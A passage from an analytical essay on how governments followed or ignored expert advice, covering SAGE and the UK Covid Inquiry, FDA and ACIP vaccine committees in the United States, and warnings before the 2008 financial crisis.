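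After each meeting the secretariat wrote minutes as a consensus statement, the co-chairs approved them, and officials circulated them across government. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, put the delay at two days at most. Whitty and Vallance also briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person and tried to describe the range of opinion. The scientists received very little feedback, so they could not measure how far the government followed their advice. Lucy Yardley, a co-chair of SPI-B, told the Inquiry that it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE had affected.

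Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling group, objected that the minutes left out minority views and so gave ministers too narrow a set of options. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended the practice, arguing that a prime minister who heard several opinions would ask Whitty and Vallance which one to believe and end up relying on one person's view. Hallett mostly agrees with Van-Tam but wants future minutes to state how confident the group is and to offer a range of options. A panel can work by consensus and still report minority views, as TEAP, the technical panel on ozone, is required to do, although TEAP has months to write a report.

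SAGE's advice was secret at first because the government normally released minutes only after a crisis. The government published a first batch of papers on 20 March 2020, the names of participants who had agreed to be identified on 4 May, and the minutes of all meetings to date on 29 May. After that, minutes usually appeared within two weeks unless ministers were still considering the policy. Meanwhile, David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, that gave its advice in public.

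During the secret period, ministers said they were "following the science", or something similar, at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Vallance and Whitty both told the Inquiry that the phrase was a mistake, because ministers were rightly weighing economic and social matters too. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, called it a "shield" for unpopular decisions, a mild case of the blame-shifting that Koppl and colleagues describe. Hallett thinks the phrase may have contributed to the abuse some scientists received.

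### March 2020

The government's initial plan was to slow the spread of the virus. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than scientists had estimated and that the plan could leave hospitals overwhelmed, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March SAGE advised more social distancing as soon as possible, and the same day the government asked people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and avoid social contact. These measures were voluntary, and a mandatory lockdown followed on 23 March.

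Ministers could hardly have acted faster on the advice of 16 March. Participants disagree about whether ministers then wasted a week. Vallance told the Inquiry that SAGE had been calling for urgent, strict action from 16 March. The blog julesandjames (2023) disputes this and argues that documents from the time contain no such call. The dispute depends on how fast SAGE thought infections were growing. Infections grow 2.6-fold in a week if they double every five days, and fivefold if they double every three days. If SAGE believed the slower figure, it could reasonably have wanted to see whether voluntary measures worked.

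In October 2021, the House of Commons health and science committees had already jointly reported that the delay was a deliberate policy, proposed by official scientific advisers and adopted by all four governments. The MPs concluded that the policy was wrong and had raised the death toll. On their account, the harm came from the governments following the advice almost completely.

Dominic Cummings, Johnson's most senior aide in 2020, made a harsher version of the same objection when Module 2 came out in November 2025. In a statement summarised by BBC News, he accused the Inquiry of covering up how wrong the scientists had been. He wrote that experts had "advised us to do almost nothing" because the country would reach natural herd immunity by September. Cummings is not a neutral witness, as the Inquiry criticised him by name, and he had declined its offer to respond before publication. "Almost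 nothing" is also a poor description of the advice of 16 March. But his account of the weeks before that overlaps with the MPs', and partly with Hallett's. BBC News' *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports her finding that government scientists underestimated the speed of the virus. At first they advised holding restrictions back until nearer the peak, to help build up herd immunity.

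All three accounts agree that the early advice was poor, but they differ mainly on whether ministers should have acted without better advice. Hallett thinks they should have, and calls February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. All four governments knew that in the reasonable worst case the virus would infect up to 80 per cent of the population and kill a great many people. They also learned that testing and tracing were inadequate. Hallett's argument is convincing about preparation, since a minister does not need a committee's permission to ask for a lockdown plan. It is less convincing about timing, because Johnson would have had to overrule his own scientists to restrict social contact in the first week of March.

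The scientists were also guessing what ministers would accept, because the government had not told them what it was prepared to do. John Edmunds, a modeller at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, told the Inquiry that his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail because it was not clear to him that "such radical measures were politically acceptable". The modellers spent less time on the option that the government took about three weeks later.

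### What the figure of 23,000 deaths measures

The most quoted finding of Module 2 is an estimate that England would have had 48 per cent fewer deaths in the first wave, up to 1 July 2020, or about 23,000 fewer, if the government had imposed the lockdown a week earlier. The percentage came from a model by Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and colleagues, and the Inquiry worked out the number of deaths itself. In its executive summary, the Inquiry wrote that modelling had "established" the result.

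In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, objected to that wording. Its head, Humpherson, wrote in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (2026) that "established" overstated how certain a model can be. Humpherson had also checked with Ferguson which scenario the model described. The Inquiry's summary implied that only the mandatory lockdown moved, from 23 to 16 March, but the model also moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier.

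The model behind the estimate of 23,000 deaths assumes voluntary restrictions from about 9 March, four days before it was clear, according to the Inquiry, how far the virus had spread. The figure therefore estimates the deaths caused by running the whole response a week late, including the part of the delay that came from the scientists. If ministers had gone straight to a mandatory lockdown on 16 March, the same model would presumably show fewer than 23,000 lives saved. Nobody in the exchange has published that number, so the estimate cannot be divided between late advice and late decisions.

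The Inquiry's secretary replied the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* (Connah, 2026). He accepted that "established" was too definite and promised stronger checks on summaries. He noted that the full report uses "estimated" and "could have", and that the Imperial paper had not spelled out its assumption about the voluntary measures. He also argued that the overall finding stood, because it rested on all the evidence, not one model.

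Many witnesses told the Inquiry that the lockdown came too late. allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, an article by another witness, reports that most of them thought it should have come a week earlier, and that Matt Hancock, then health secretary, said three weeks. But their agreement in hindsight that earlier was better does not confirm the figure of 23,000. Models of this kind also usually assume that people change their behaviour only when the government intervenes, whereas in 2020 people often changed it unpredictably.

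### September 2020

By September ministers knew much more about the virus and had far better data. Cases were rising again, and England had just introduced the "rule of six", which limited most gatherings to six people. SAGE had warned that such restrictions were unlikely to be effective, according to the Inquiry's executive summary, which the local blogger Owl (2025) reproduced in *Covid Inquiry*.

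SAGE met on 21 September and estimated that infections could be doubling as fast as every seven days. The *SAGE 58 minutes* (2020) contain a shortlist of five measures:

- a "circuit breaker", meaning a short lockdown to bring infections back down
- advice to work from home for everyone who could
- a ban on contact inside the home with other households, except support bubbles
- the closure of bars, restaurants, cafes, indoor gyms and services such as hairdressers
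- online teaching at universities and colleges unless teaching in person was essential

The scientists were highly confident that faster and stricter action would prevent more deaths. They also acknowledged that the evidence on individual measures was "generally weak" and that ministers would need to consider an economic analysis alongside theirs.

The next day Johnson told people to work from home if they could and ordered pubs and restaurants to close at 10pm. Working from home was the only measure on SAGE's list that the government adopted at the time, as The Independent pointed out when the minutes came out on 12 October. The minutes had taken three weeks to appear instead of the usual two, and the government released them a few hours after Johnson announced the next set of restrictions.

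Johnson had heard competing views at a meeting on 20 September before he refused. Edmunds and Angela McLean, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, put the mainstream case. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both of Oxford, argued against it, and Anders Tegnell described Sweden's approach. Edmunds showed data indicating that waiting would lead to far more cases. Johnson (2023), in *Written Statement of Boris Johnson*, recalled that he greatly respected Edmunds but had always put him "at the gloomier end of the spectrum". He wanted to give the rule of six a chance.

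This looks like selective adherence, following advice when it fits what one already believes. But it's hard to be sure, because a prime minister who wanted an honest test of the consensus would also have invited its critics, and Hallett wants more dissenting voices in the advisory process. Johnson's repeated changes of mind through September and October are better evidence against him, because someone who had weighed both cases and rejected the circuit breaker would have had less reason to waver.

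The economic case against a circuit breaker was also thin. A Treasury paper for the chancellor called it "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one, as infections continued to rise. Clare Lombardelli, the Treasury's chief economic adviser, told the Inquiry that there were too many unknowns to model either course. If so, the Treasury also had little basis for calling a circuit breaker "catastrophic". Ministers had estimates of infections but only verbal descriptions of the economic harm. There was no economic counterpart to SAGE, and the government did not publish the economic advice it received.

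Some of the resistance probably came from not understanding the science. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in his diary that Johnson had struggled with the idea of doubling times and "just couldn't get it". Other ministers often mistook the modellers' scenarios, which explored what would happen under stated assumptions, for forecasts. At the end of October the government publicly justified a second lockdown with worst-case scenarios that assumed no countermeasures. When those scenarios did not happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for getting their predictions wrong.

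England's second lockdown began on 5 November and lasted four weeks. Hallett concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October could have made it shorter and milder, and "might conceivably" have avoided it. By 1 October the government had adopted one of SAGE's five proposed measures. By 5 November it had adopted at least four in some form, but six weeks later and for longer than SAGE had proposed.

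### The same advice in four nations

The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also drew on SAGE, which makes the autumn of 2020 a rough natural experiment. Welsh ministers received clear advice on 5 October that they needed further restrictions. On 11 October they asked for modelling of a two-week "firebreak", which they began on 23 October. Hallett thinks it came too late to cut transmission much, and Wales had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations from August to December.

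Northern Ireland's advisers recommended six weeks of restrictions, but the Executive, divided along party lines, chose four, starting on 16 October. It then extended the restrictions for a week and let them lapse for another, during which cases rose by 25 per cent, before bringing them back for two more weeks. Scotland quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

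These cases support SAGE's advice to act quickly. They give less support to the circuit breaker, because the two governments that tried one had poor results, although both acted late. Scotland's success also does not fit well with SAGE's warning that measures should not apply to too small an area, though Wales had tried local restrictions and failed. The four places differed in population, politics and the timing of their outbreaks, so comparing them can't settle which measure worked. Even a perfectly timed circuit breaker would not have stopped the more transmissible Alpha variant, which led all four governments to return to restrictions around the end of the year.

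### Followed advice and good advice

In March 2020 ministers broadly followed SAGE's advice, including on timing, and in September they rejected most of the measures on its list. Yet the MPs condemned the advice of early March, while Hallett thinks Johnson should have taken the advice of September. The rate at which a government follows advice therefore doesn't measure how good the advice is, and a government that always follows its experts will repeat their mistakes.

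Advice can be both widely followed and sound. When the Delta variant arrived in 2021, all four governments followed advice to delay lifting restrictions while more people were vaccinated, and Hallett approves of that decision. It was an easier decision because vaccines meant the delay would end.

In Sweden, ministers mostly left the response to the Public Health Agency, which relied on voluntary advice and did not impose a general lockdown. The government followed expert advice about as closely as a government can. The official Corona Commission, which reported in February 2022, thought the voluntary approach was broadly right but that stronger action was needed in February and March 2020. It also criticised ministers for depending too heavily on the agency's assessments.

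Sweden's results can be read as evidence for or against its approach. Its death rate in the first wave was much higher than Norway's or Finland's, but its excess mortality over 2020–2022 was among the lowest in Europe. Swedish ministers, like British ones in March 2020, had nobody whose job was to tell them that the experts might be wrong.

### The government's reply of March 2026

Hallett's Module 2 report made 19 recommendations. These are also advice to governments, so they can be scored in the same way. The UK Government (2026) responded on 25 March 2026. It left two recommendations to Northern Ireland, one on the status of its chief medical officer and one on the confidentiality of ministers' discussions. It said that it "broadly agrees" with the rest and set out actions under each.

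The government clearly accepted some of the recommendations. The prime minister will arrange formal cover in case he cannot work during an emergency. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland will have places at SAGE from the start of a crisis, initially as observers. The Government Office for Science, which runs SAGE, will refresh its register of experts and review the terms on which scientists serve by 2027. Ministers are also preparing to bring into force a legal duty on public bodies to consider socio-economic disadvantage.

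Much of what the government agreed to do, it had already done. It updated its crisis handbook, the Amber Book, in April 2025, seven months before Hallett's Module 2 report, and cited it in reply to many of the recommendations. It had revised the guidance on publishing SAGE papers in 2024. Module 1 may have prompted some of this work, but the Module 2 recommendations came too late to have caused it. The government also agreed to review the Civil Contingencies Act, the main emergency powers law, as part of a review of the Act's regulations that the law already required by March 2027. An acceptance rate calculated from this document would be high, but it would be a poor measure of Hallett's influence.

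The government kept its discretion on several points. Hallett wanted it to publish scientific, economic and social advice routinely in an emergency. In its reply, the government promises to publish SAGE papers as soon as practicable but leaves other publication to "the government of the day", with no specific commitment on the economic advice that stayed secret in 2020. Hallett also wanted Parliament to approve sweeping emergency rules before they take effect, as standard procedure with only clear exceptions, but the government prefers to decide case by case. It also doubts that a single website for all restrictions would work, because the four governments own different information and people trust different sources.

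The government's clearest refusal concerns Hallett's recommendation of a law requiring officials in England to assess how their decisions affect children's rights. The government does not intend to legislate "at this time". It argues that a legal duty could turn the assessments into a mechanical exercise, and it cites Hallett's remark that many decision-makers may have felt they had no time for formal assessments in the pandemic. That remark could also support a legal duty, since officials short of time are most likely to skip work that no law requires. The government says it will look at the question again when the Inquiry publishes its report on children and young people.

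## Drug and vaccine committees in the United States

SAGE gave ministers pages of agreed text, and its own members could rarely tell which decisions they had affected. The committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) mostly answer yes or no, in public, about one product at a time. This makes it unusually easy to count how often the agency follows their advice, and researchers have done so several times. Officials also adopted the advice of a US vaccine committee almost routinely, until the health secretary dismissed all its members in June 2025.

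### A vote, then a decision

The FDA decides which medicines, vaccines and medical devices companies may sell. When an application raises a hard question, the agency can ask a committee of outside experts, usually about 15 people. A typical question is whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients. The company and the FDA's own reviewers present the evidence, members of the public can speak, and each committee member then votes on the record. The vote does not bind the agency, but each application has a deadline, so the agency usually decides within months and anyone can compare its decision with the vote.

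*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) compared the committees' advice with the FDA's decisions for 2008 to 2015. Across 376 voting meetings, the FDA went against its advisers 22 per cent of the time, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. It did so more often when the committee was divided. Speeches by members of the public, committee members' conflicts of interest and press coverage made no measurable difference.

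When the FDA disagreed with a committee, it tended to be less willing than its advisers to approve new products or to make safety changes to products already on sale. Disagreement was most common over safety. The agency departed from the vote after 13 of 27 meetings on safety measures, and in 12 of those cases it was more lenient than its advisers, according to RAPS's *When FDA and advisory committees disagree*, an article from a professional society for regulatory specialists. The researchers counted a failure to act within a year as leniency, so some of the 12 may have been delays rather than refusals. Excluding the safety meetings lowers the rate of disagreement only to about 20 per cent.

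Newer counts show more agreement. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the agency's action matched the vote in 85 per cent of 88 meetings on drugs. The consultancy 3D Communications found 86 per cent agreement for 2017 to 2022, as reported in Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. The counts cover different mixes of drugs, devices and safety questions, so the rise from 78 per cent may partly reflect those differences.

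Researchers are less sure whether the FDA tends to be stricter or more lenient than its advisers when it disagrees with them. Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. They found that the agency more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote, which is close to the opposite of the earlier result. The length of follow-up may explain part of the conflict. A company whose drug the FDA turns down can return with more data and win approval years later, so studies that follow drugs for longer may count more approvals. Quick approvals after a negative vote seem to be rare. 3D Communications found six in six years, and the FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm against its advisers' view caused an outcry.

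Much of the 85 per cent agreement could also be due to chance. In the 88 meetings from 2017 to 2021, three votes were tied, and 72 per cent of the rest favoured the product. If the FDA had ignored the votes but had also favoured the product 72 per cent of the time, its decisions would still have matched them in about 60 per cent of cases.

That leaves a real association, but Daval and colleagues list three explanations for it. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may correctly predict what it would have done anyway, or the agency may set up the meeting to get the answer it wants. The FDA has some means of setting up meetings this way, because temporary members cast half the votes in the 88 meetings. The majority view among temporary members matched the agency's decision in 77 meetings, compared with 71 for permanent members. This difference fits the third explanation, but a gap of six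 meetings could easily be chance.

The FDA can avoid unwelcome advice more simply by not asking for it. The number of committee meetings fell by more than half between 2010 and 2021, and the agency rarely reconvened its advisers before approving a drug they had earlier voted against. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as the agency using committees for public legitimacy and avoiding them when a reversal might embarrass it. Daval and colleagues also mention another possible reason, that meetings take a lot of time and money. Whatever the reason, the agreement rate covers only the products that the FDA chose to bring to a committee.

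### How a vaccine vote became free vaccines

The FDA decides whether a company may sell a vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends who should get it. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the CDC on these recommendations since 1964. Small working groups, which included people from medical societies, reviewed the research and drafted recommendations. The full committee voted on them, and the CDC's director decided whether to adopt them. Each year, usually in the autumn, ACIP also voted on the next year's immunisation schedule, the list of vaccines that doctors should offer at each age.

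No statute requires the CDC to publish an immunization schedule (Congressional Research Service, *The 2026 Childhood Immunization Schedule*, 2026), but Congress built ACIP's recommendations into other laws. Private insurers must cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends at no cost to the patient. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the veterans' health service must also cover them. The Vaccines for Children programme buys vaccines for poorer families from a list that ACIP draws up. An FDA committee's vote does not create obligations like these.

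Officials adopted the advice of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) so regularly that exceptions made news. In September 2021, the CDC's director overrode a 9 to 6 vote and recommended Covid-19 boosters for people at high risk of exposure at work. Federal judge Brian Murphy found in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that for decades the CDC had treated its role as beginning only after ACIP made a recommendation. The CDC's written procedures described this sequence, but nobody had tested whether a director was legally obliged to follow it.

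### After June 2025

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. became health secretary in February 2025. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), a Reuters report, describes him as an anti-vaccine activist. In May, without consulting ACIP, he ordered the CDC to stop recommending Covid-19 vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children. On 9 June he dismissed all 17 ACIP members, saying this would restore public trust in vaccines, and two days later he named the first replacements. He also removed medical societies from the committee's working groups, calling them special interests.

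The new committee and the government then made a series of changes. Several moved a vaccine from "routine", where doctors give it unless there is a reason not to, to "shared clinical decision-making", where the doctor and the patient or parent decide case by case.

| Date | Change | ACIP's part | Court ruling, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Covid-19 vaccine no longer recommended in pregnancy; case by case for healthy children | Not consulted | Not suspended |
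| June 2025 | Flu vaccines to stop using the preservative thimerosal | Voted for it | Suspended |
| September 2025 | Covid-19 vaccine case by case for adults and children | Voted for it | Suspended |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccine, including the dose at birth, case by case if the mother tests negative | Voted for it, 8 to 3 | Suspended |
| January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccines cut from 17 to 11 | Not consulted | Suspended |

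The January change was the largest. In December 2025 President Trump had directed the health department to compare the American schedule with those of "peer, developed countries". Two officials wrote an assessment, and one of them was Martin Kulldorff, whom Kennedy had earlier appointed to ACIP. The heads of three other health agencies used the assessment to recommend a new schedule, which the CDC's acting director approved on 5 January. No vaccine left the schedule, but several, including those against rotavirus and flu, were no longer routinely recommended.

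The Congressional Research Service compared the assessment with ACIP's earlier practice and found that it contained almost nothing about American health care and little about how much disease the vaccines prevent in the United States. Denmark, the assessment's main comparison, does not recommend rotavirus vaccine for all infants because Danish children very rarely die of the infection once in hospital. Finland, Norway and Sweden had a similar amount of disease and do recommend it because it keeps children out of hospital. Before the United States introduced the vaccine in 2006, rotavirus put 55,000 to 70,000 young American children in hospital each year and killed 20 to 60. By 2017 vaccination had cut those hospital stays by about 80 per cent.

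The assessment also argued that softer recommendations would raise vaccination rates by rebuilding trust, but cited no study showing this. In April 2025, two months before the dismissals, the old ACIP was considering a softer recommendation for children's Covid-19 vaccines and had looked at what happened to vaccination rates after earlier changes of that kind. The assessment omitted this step, which the committee had treated as routine, though the new schedule might still have been defensible on other grounds.

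### The court case

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025, at first only over the Covid-19 order. On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that they were likely to win their challenges to the January schedule and the committee's membership. He suspended the schedule, the appointments of 13 members and all the votes they had taken. He did not suspend the May 2025 order because it was unclear whether a court could still review it.

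Murphy reasoned that if the CDC could set the schedule without ACIP, the references to ACIP in the laws on insurance, Medicaid and veterans' care would mean nothing. The government replied that the secretary's general power to advise the states left the matter to officials' discretion. Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of sponsoring lunches with measles patients, and the government's lawyer said it could not.

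On the membership, Murphy relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such committees to be "fairly balanced" in the views they represent and the work they do. By his most generous count, only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, a heart specialist, a transplant surgeon and a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines. He accepted that many were experts in their own fields but called them "distinctly unqualified" for this committee. Choosing members had traditionally taken about two years and involved open nominations, letters of recommendation and a steering committee. Kennedy's department took less than four months.

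The ruling is preliminary, and parts of it are open to challenge. Murphy said it was a close call whether the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm. He also noted that the government had given him little information about the members beyond the short biographies on ACIP's website, so some may know more about vaccines than the record showed. The government appealed in April, but it contested only the suspension of the 13 members, not the parts of the ruling on the schedule and the votes.

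In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) argued for the government that one judge had frozen the national immunisation system, because ACIP's two remaining members were too few for a quorum. At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges seemed sympathetic. The chief judge, David Barron, said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. ACIP had not met since the ruling. It had cancelled two meetings and was likely to cancel its October meeting too.

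While the appeal was pending, Trump signed an order on 29 May that called the assessment a "guiding resource" and directed the CDC and ACIP to review it alongside recent clinical data, then update the schedule as far as the law allowed. The order gave ACIP, a committee meant to advise the government, a starting point chosen by the government.

### States and medical societies

Before the courts ruled, the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule in August 2025, other medical societies did the same, and some states wrote those schedules into their rules. Kennedy responded to the Academy on social media that doctors who departed from the CDC's official list "are not shielded from liability" under the law on vaccine injuries. Murphy later quoted the post against the government, whose lawyers were arguing that the CDC's schedule consisted of recommendations without legal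 force.

In February 2026, fifteen states announced a lawsuit over the January schedule and the replacement of ACIP's members, according to *Immunizations Brief* (2026), AMGA's newsletter for medical groups. State legislators proposed more than 400 bills for and against vaccination, of which nine had become law by late July, and no state ended its childhood vaccination requirements, according to *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), a fortnightly update from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

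These responses kept much of the old advice in use but weakened the advantage of having a single committee. The federal government, a family's state and its paediatrician may now use different vaccine lists. Insurers' coverage requirements still depend on ACIP, even if the paediatrician's list differs.

### Independence and appointments

The CDC adopted all three of the new committee's votes in the table. It had also adopted nearly all of the old committee's advice, so its adoption rate in 2025 was not unusual.

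But the committee's influence had probably fallen a great deal. When it voted in September to make children's Covid-19 vaccination a case-by-case decision, it endorsed what the CDC had already done in May on Kennedy's order. The January assessment then cited the September and December votes as support, while the government made its other changes without consulting the committee. The government seems to have used the committee to legitimize its own decisions. That is only part of the explanation, since the new members did not vote as a bloc and three of them opposed the hepatitis B change.

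The old committee's high acceptance rate may partly reflect officials agreeing with people whom officials had chosen, as Kennedy's defenders could argue, since every health secretary appoints advisers. Officials and vaccine specialists also have similar training and read the same research, and they worked together on the recommendations before each vote. Murphy also accepted that an agency can balance a committee in many legitimate ways. But the old appointment procedure was slow and involved many outsiders, which made it hard for any one secretary to choose members for their conclusions. Kennedy could skip it because it rested mainly on habit and the department's own guidance.

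Koppl and colleagues expected docile advice mainly from ad hoc groups, but ACIP was 61 years old when Kennedy dismissed all its members in a day. A committee's age offers little protection if one person controls all the seats and can dismiss everyone at once.

The FDA's lower agreement rate is some reassurance that it does not pick advisers for their conclusions. An agency that did would seldom need to overrule its committees, and the FDA has overruled its own somewhere between one time in seven and one time in five.

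Giving ACIP's recommendations legal force did not fully protect the committee either. Because Congress had tied insurance coverage to those recommendations, anyone who controlled the committee could change which vaccines millions of people get free, which gave people a reason to seek control of it. The same laws gave Murphy grounds for suspending the January schedule. The 17 dismissed members did not get their seats back, but nobody in the case had asked him to reinstate them. The FDA's committees have less legal protection, since the agency can approve most drugs without consulting them.

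## Warnings before the 2008 financial crisis

An FDA committee answers a question the agency has asked about a decision it must soon make. Most of the economists who warned about the financial system before 2008 were not answering a government's question, and nobody was obliged to reply to them. The crisis began in the summer of 2007, when losses on American mortgages left banks unsure which of them were solvent and lending seized up. According to the usual account, experts saw the crisis coming and governments ignored them.

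Before the 2008 financial crisis, some advisers never gave a clear warning, and others gave one without saying who should do what. In at least one case, officials heard a specific proposal and rejected it. Only this last kind of failure is plainly a refusal of advice.

### The Bank for International Settlements

Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which does research and hosts their officials every two months. William White was its economic adviser until 2008. In August 2003 he and a colleague, Claudio Borio, presented their concerns at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The published version, *Whither monetary and financial stability?* (2004), includes a note that the views are not necessarily those of the BIS. White gave a public lecture with the same title at the Czech National Bank that October.

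The BIS's *75th Annual Report*, from 2005, explained how low interest rates and deregulated finance could lead to a boom and then a bust. Globalisation was holding inflation down, so central banks that aimed at low inflation had no reason to raise interest rates. Deregulated financial systems could supply more credit than before, and cheap credit encouraged people to borrow more. A bust would weaken the whole economy because prices can fall while debts stay the same. The report noted that household debt was at record levels and that house prices in many countries had never been higher.

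But the report drew cautious conclusions. It said that people would hardly agree that the world economy had imminent "problems", only that it had "exposures", which might unwind gradually or suddenly. It admitted that there was no clear benchmark for when debts or house prices were too high. Raising interest rates would reduce the exposures but could also raise unemployment, so perhaps the best to hope for was "opportunistic" progress, made when other priorities allowed. Its firmest advice was for the United States to cut government spending and raise taxes, largely because of the country's deficit with the rest of the world. White (2006), in *Procyclicality in the financial system*, called a bad outcome "only a possibility" and asked whether a new framework for financial stability might be useful.

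A central banker could have agreed with nearly all of the BIS's warnings from 2003 to 2006 and changed very little. The warnings therefore belong mostly with advice that didn't recommend a definite action to anyone in particular.

The BIS's *77th Annual Report 2006/07* (2007), published on 24 June 2007, was more direct. It listed four concerns: inflation, a worse American slowdown, disruptive exchange rate changes and asset prices that left no room for bad news. It said that tighter policy seemed called for, above all in countries with large external deficits. But it also judged that banks were generally stronger than at a similar point in earlier cycles and had enough capital for the likely strains. Journalists took opposite messages from it. A Telegraph article, reproduced in Naked Capitalism's *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (2007), described a dangerous credit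 bubble that could end in a 1930s-style slump. The news agency AFP, in The Financial Express' *BIS urges tightening of monetary policy* (2007), began by reporting that the global economy was in good health.

The advice also came too late. Within weeks the French bank BNP Paribas had stopped investors from withdrawing money from three of its funds, and the crisis had begun. Central banks that followed the report at once would have been raising interest rates just as lending dried up.

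White thinks the officials he was trying to reach never passed the warnings on to their colleagues at home. In remarks to a Cambridge conference, White (2010) said that at least two people who attended the Federal Reserve's interest rate meetings were always present at the BIS's meetings in Basel. Yet Bill Poole, who had attended the Federal Reserve's meetings for more than a decade, wrote that nobody had ever raised such issues there before the crisis. White was a disappointed adviser, and his account is partly second-hand. Other officials did discuss related subjects. According to the BIS's *77th Annual Report*, finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the main financial centres met in Frankfurt in March 2007 and discussed corporate borrowing, hedge funds and the trade in credit risk.

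### Rajan at Jackson Hole

Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a more specific warning to a more influential audience. He spoke on 27 August 2005 at a Jackson Hole conference in honour of Alan Greenspan, who was nearing the end of 18 years as chairman of the Federal Reserve. The heads of the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were also on the programme.

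Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that the way fund managers earn their money encourages them to take risks. A manager who beats competitors attracts much more new money than one who does badly loses. The most tempting risks are those that investors cannot see. For example, a manager can sell guarantees against a borrower's default and collect premiums for years with no sign of danger until the borrower defaults. Managers also copy one another, because no single manager looks bad if they all lose money together. Low interest rates make these problems worse by pushing managers to look harder for returns.

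Optimists replied that banks had sold much of their risk to investors who could bear it. Rajan answered that banks usually had to keep the first losses on the loans they packaged and sold, and that they went on to take new and more complicated risks. In a panic, other institutions might doubt the banks' soundness, and the banks would then be unable to supply cash to everyone else. He thought the result might be a greater, "albeit still small", probability of a catastrophic meltdown.

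He suggested that regulators look beyond banks to institutions such as hedge funds, and that top managers invest perhaps 10 per cent of their pay in the assets they managed and keep it there until a year after they left. But he gave the speech as his personal view, said he would "only speculate" about remedies, and described financial markets as "in extremely healthy shape". He said his pay rule was no cure-all because the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had owned large stakes in it.

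Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied the same morning. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) argued that new financial products spread risk and made the system more resilient. As evidence, he noted that lenders had kept lending between 2001 and 2003 despite a steep fall in share prices and rising defaults. Japan, which still relied on old-fashioned banks, had suffered the worst financial strains of any industrial economy in the previous 15 years. Kohn also expected firms that employed fund managers to restrain them, since the firms wanted to stay in business. He warned that regulating pay could backfire, as it had when Congress changed the tax treatment of executive pay in 1993 and so encouraged companies to grant stock options. But he agreed that markets needed better disclosure and safer systems for settling trades.

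Kohn and Rajan disagreed mainly about whether a calm period was evidence of safety. Kohn took two decades of steadier growth as evidence that the system had become safer. Rajan had already pointed out that hidden risks of this kind leave conditions calm until a disaster occurs, so the calm was consistent with both views. The 2001–03 test was not conclusive either, because a fall in share prices may do less damage than a shock to credit. Kohn's doubts about regulating pay were more reasonable, and Rajan shared some of them.

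Officials heard this advice and gave reasons for rejecting it, a response most advisers do not get. But Kohn was also an expert, and many economists shared his view, so the dispute was between two groups of experts, one of which held power.

Later accounts made Rajan's reception sound more hostile than the host bank's summary did. Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009), which drew on a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, had called Rajan "misguided". The bank's summary, *The Greenspan Era* (Kahn, 2005), describes disagreement among participants about whether markets had become riskier and whether new regulation was desirable. The bank had reason to be polite about its own conference, but Kahn was writing before anyone knew who was right. Greenspan told the conference that "history has not dealt kindly" with what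 follows long periods in which investors demand little reward for risk. He also doubted that central banks could successfully target asset prices, which was close to what White wanted them to try.

### What the IMF told governments

Warning governments is part of the IMF's job. It regularly reviews each member's economy and publishes two global reports, the *World Economic Outlook* and the *Global Financial Stability Report*. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined what the IMF had told governments between 2004 and the start of the crisis, and concluded that the IMF had not warned the countries at the centre of the crisis, or its other members, about the risks that caused it.

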